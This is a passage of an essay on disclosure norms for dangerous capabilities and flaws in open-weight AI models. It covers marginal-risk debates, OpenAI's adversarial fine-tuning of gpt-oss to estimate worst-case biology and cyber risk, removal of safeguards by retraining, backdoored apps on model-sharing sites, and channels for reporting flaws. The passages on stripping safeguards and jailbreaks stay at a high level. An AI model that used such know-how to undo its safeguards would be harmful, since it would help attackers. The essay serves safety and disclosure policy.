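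Some dangers in released models come from useful abilities rather than defects. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. Late the next month Anthropic published a report arguing that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The ability to find software vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and maintainers, so Z.ai could hardly have removed the danger without removing the benefit. Anthropic's warning could at least prompt likely targets to prepare. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells closed models, but the risk may still be real.

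A finder should therefore say whether they are reporting a defect or a dangerous capability. A defect report needs a list of affected versions and a test for the defect. For a dangerous capability, defenders need to know which kind of attack has become easier and for whom.

### Why software customs may not transfer to AI

The argument over disclosure norms for AI began with a language model called GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also drew on computer security, pointing out that software embargoes often last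 only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that the rules of computer security apply to AI. They asked how much a publication helps attackers compared with defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain if a remedy exists and they can spread it easily, or if the publication alerts them to a danger they had missed.

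Software vulnerabilities do well on this test because a patch often takes only weeks to write and can be installed automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often exploit social habits instead. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people identify one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

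They were comparing AI with flaws that can be patched. Another of their examples is a weakness in master-key locks, published in 2003, which building owners could fully remove only by giving up master keys. That weakness is much more like the flaws in old controllers and car keys. Their argument is therefore more about what happens when defenders have no easy remedy than about AI in particular.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument also applies less well to some newer AI capabilities. They were writing mainly about fake text and speech, but models can now find ordinary software bugs, which maintainers can patch. Open models help those maintainers as well as attackers.

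### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of openness reply that critics often count harm that would have happened anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and older tools. Their method also requires an analyst to describe the threat, the existing defences and how easily defenders could adapt. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete.

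Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from using models to search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and there was no good defence against them.

They also point to benefits that a security analysis leaves out. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, a hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company, and society becomes less dependent on a few suppliers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in the same MIT Technology Review report, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power.

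The judgement about software flaws needs revising. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders may still have a lead of about eight months, which is plenty for a Linux maintainer who merges a fix in days, but no lead is long enough for someone whose equipment will never get a patch.

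People also disagree about what to compare a new model with. If a similar open model already exists, releasing another adds little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer compares its model only with the latest release, each step can look small while the total risk keeps rising. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one release adds, but it cannot show when the total has become too high. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework for assessing marginal risk is not enough to decide on a release, partly because it does not weigh risks against benefits or account for unknown dangers.

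### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers had usually measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, which shows little about a copy an attacker has altered. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The team assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

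The team compared these versions with leading open-weight models of the time and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead of o3 on one test, behind on the other three |
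| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with no clear gain from the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No model succeeded without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss but kept the altered versions private.

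This was much better preparation than counting refusals, and publishing it let outsiders see how OpenAI reached its decision. The comparison with o3 was close, though. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on a biology test, while Wallace and colleagues reported it one point ahead, probably because the two papers tested different versions. Most of the tests also measured useful knowledge and skills rather than actual attacks.

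The errors bias the results in different directions. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss advanced beyond them. But their training dataset was fairly small, and an attacker might find a more effective approach. Attackers can also keep trying for years after release, using techniques that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

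Like critics of marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues warn about a gradual rise in risk, and they say developers should consider absolute risk too. Their results also show how quickly a judgement of marginal risk becomes outdated. A developer repeating the comparison in late 2026 would be using far stronger open models as the baseline, so a model that adds only a little risk to that baseline could be much more dangerous than the one in the original comparison.

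### Safeguards that developers have to build in before release

If a developer leaves dangerous knowledge out of the training data, users have no safeguard to switch off. OpenAI reduced its use of several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, but this did not substantially change the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues cite more encouraging work in which removing material on a whole scientific field from the training data left a model with much less knowledge of biological threats, even after some retraining.

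Filtering seems to work less well for general behaviour, such as a tendency to be abusive. It may not suit hacking knowledge either, because defenders need much of it too. Casper and colleagues add that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make tampering difficult.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first giving access through its own servers and publishing the weights later. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, recommends this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and asks whether the world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe. During the first stage, the developer can still correct unexpected behaviour, and defenders can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. This is the nearest equivalent to an embargo, but it works only if defenders get access during the delay, because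 otherwise it just postpones the risk.

### Finding somewhere to send a report

Once the weights are public, several groups can still reduce the harm:

| Who | What they can do | What to send them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Correct the next version and warn users of this one | The exact version and a way to reproduce the problem |
| Sites that host the files | Stop new downloads or display a warning | The names of the model and any modified copies |
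| Companies that run the model for customers | Add filters, watch for misuse or switch models | Enough detail to recognise an attack |
| People who build products with it | Limit what the model can see and do | The conditions in which it fails |
| Likely targets | Strengthen their own defences | The kind of attack to expect |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removing a model from a website a significant barrier to many casual users, though removal does not affect copies that people already have. Sites can be slow to act. For *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), researchers notified model-sharing platforms of 27 hosted apps that contained backdoors, and the platforms had removed eight by the time the paper came out. Apps are easier to judge than model weights because people can read their code.

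Companies that run open-weight models for customers are the most useful recipients of these reports. They know which models they offer and can change them centrally, much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o. Cloud providers can help with servers that customers have exposed by accident. Ten providers accounted for about 47% of the observations in the Ollama study.

Few researchers know where to report an AI flaw, and some post it on social media. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, government agencies and others. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each company. The paper found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to their competitors.

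In 2025, Longpre and others proposed defining a flaw broadly, as any behaviour or condition that lets someone break a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended disclosure centres that would forward reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model. It also called for standard report forms and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith.

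FLARE-AI puts much of this into practice. It is a free online form with six required questions, and the reporter can send the completed form to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues designed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including CERT/CC and Hugging Face. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses. They also leave for later work the flaws that spread from one model to others built on it, which is a serious gap for open weights. For now, a finder should search for modified copies of the model and report those too.

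Sinha and colleagues oppose separate disclosure centres for AI. They argue that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether it is a model or ordinary software, and that existing security organisations already know how to coordinate many companies. FLARE-AI avoids some of this dispute by sending reports to those organisations instead of replacing them.

### What a finder can still decide after release

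By the time an outsider finds a flaw in released weights, the developer has already made the most important choices: whether to publish the weights, what to leave out of the training data, how hard to test altered copies and whether to give defenders a head start. An outsider who tests a model during a staged release should therefore report serious findings at once and ask the developer not to publish the weights until it has assessed those findings. After the weights are published, the finder can still choose whom to tell, how much to reveal and when.

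If the flaw endangers the model's own users, the finder should publish a warning soon after telling the developer and the companies that run the model. Users can switch to another version or stop connecting the model to their email and bank accounts, even if nobody fixes the old weights.

If the weakness helps people misuse the model, publishing the method would help attackers for years and do almost nothing for honest users. The finder can publish the affected versions, the type of weakness and its severity, and share the details only with people who can respond. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models' safeguards, recommends considering whether anyone can patch a weakness and how easily it transfers to other systems. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones, as Zingg and colleagues note, so the finder should also tell the developers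 of closed models, who may be able to protect their own users.

Sinha and colleagues suggest longer embargoes for unpatchable AI flaws, particularly in open models. A longer embargo makes sense while hosting companies are adding filters or a developer is about to train its next model. The finder should still set a review date, since attackers can study the released weights throughout the embargo.
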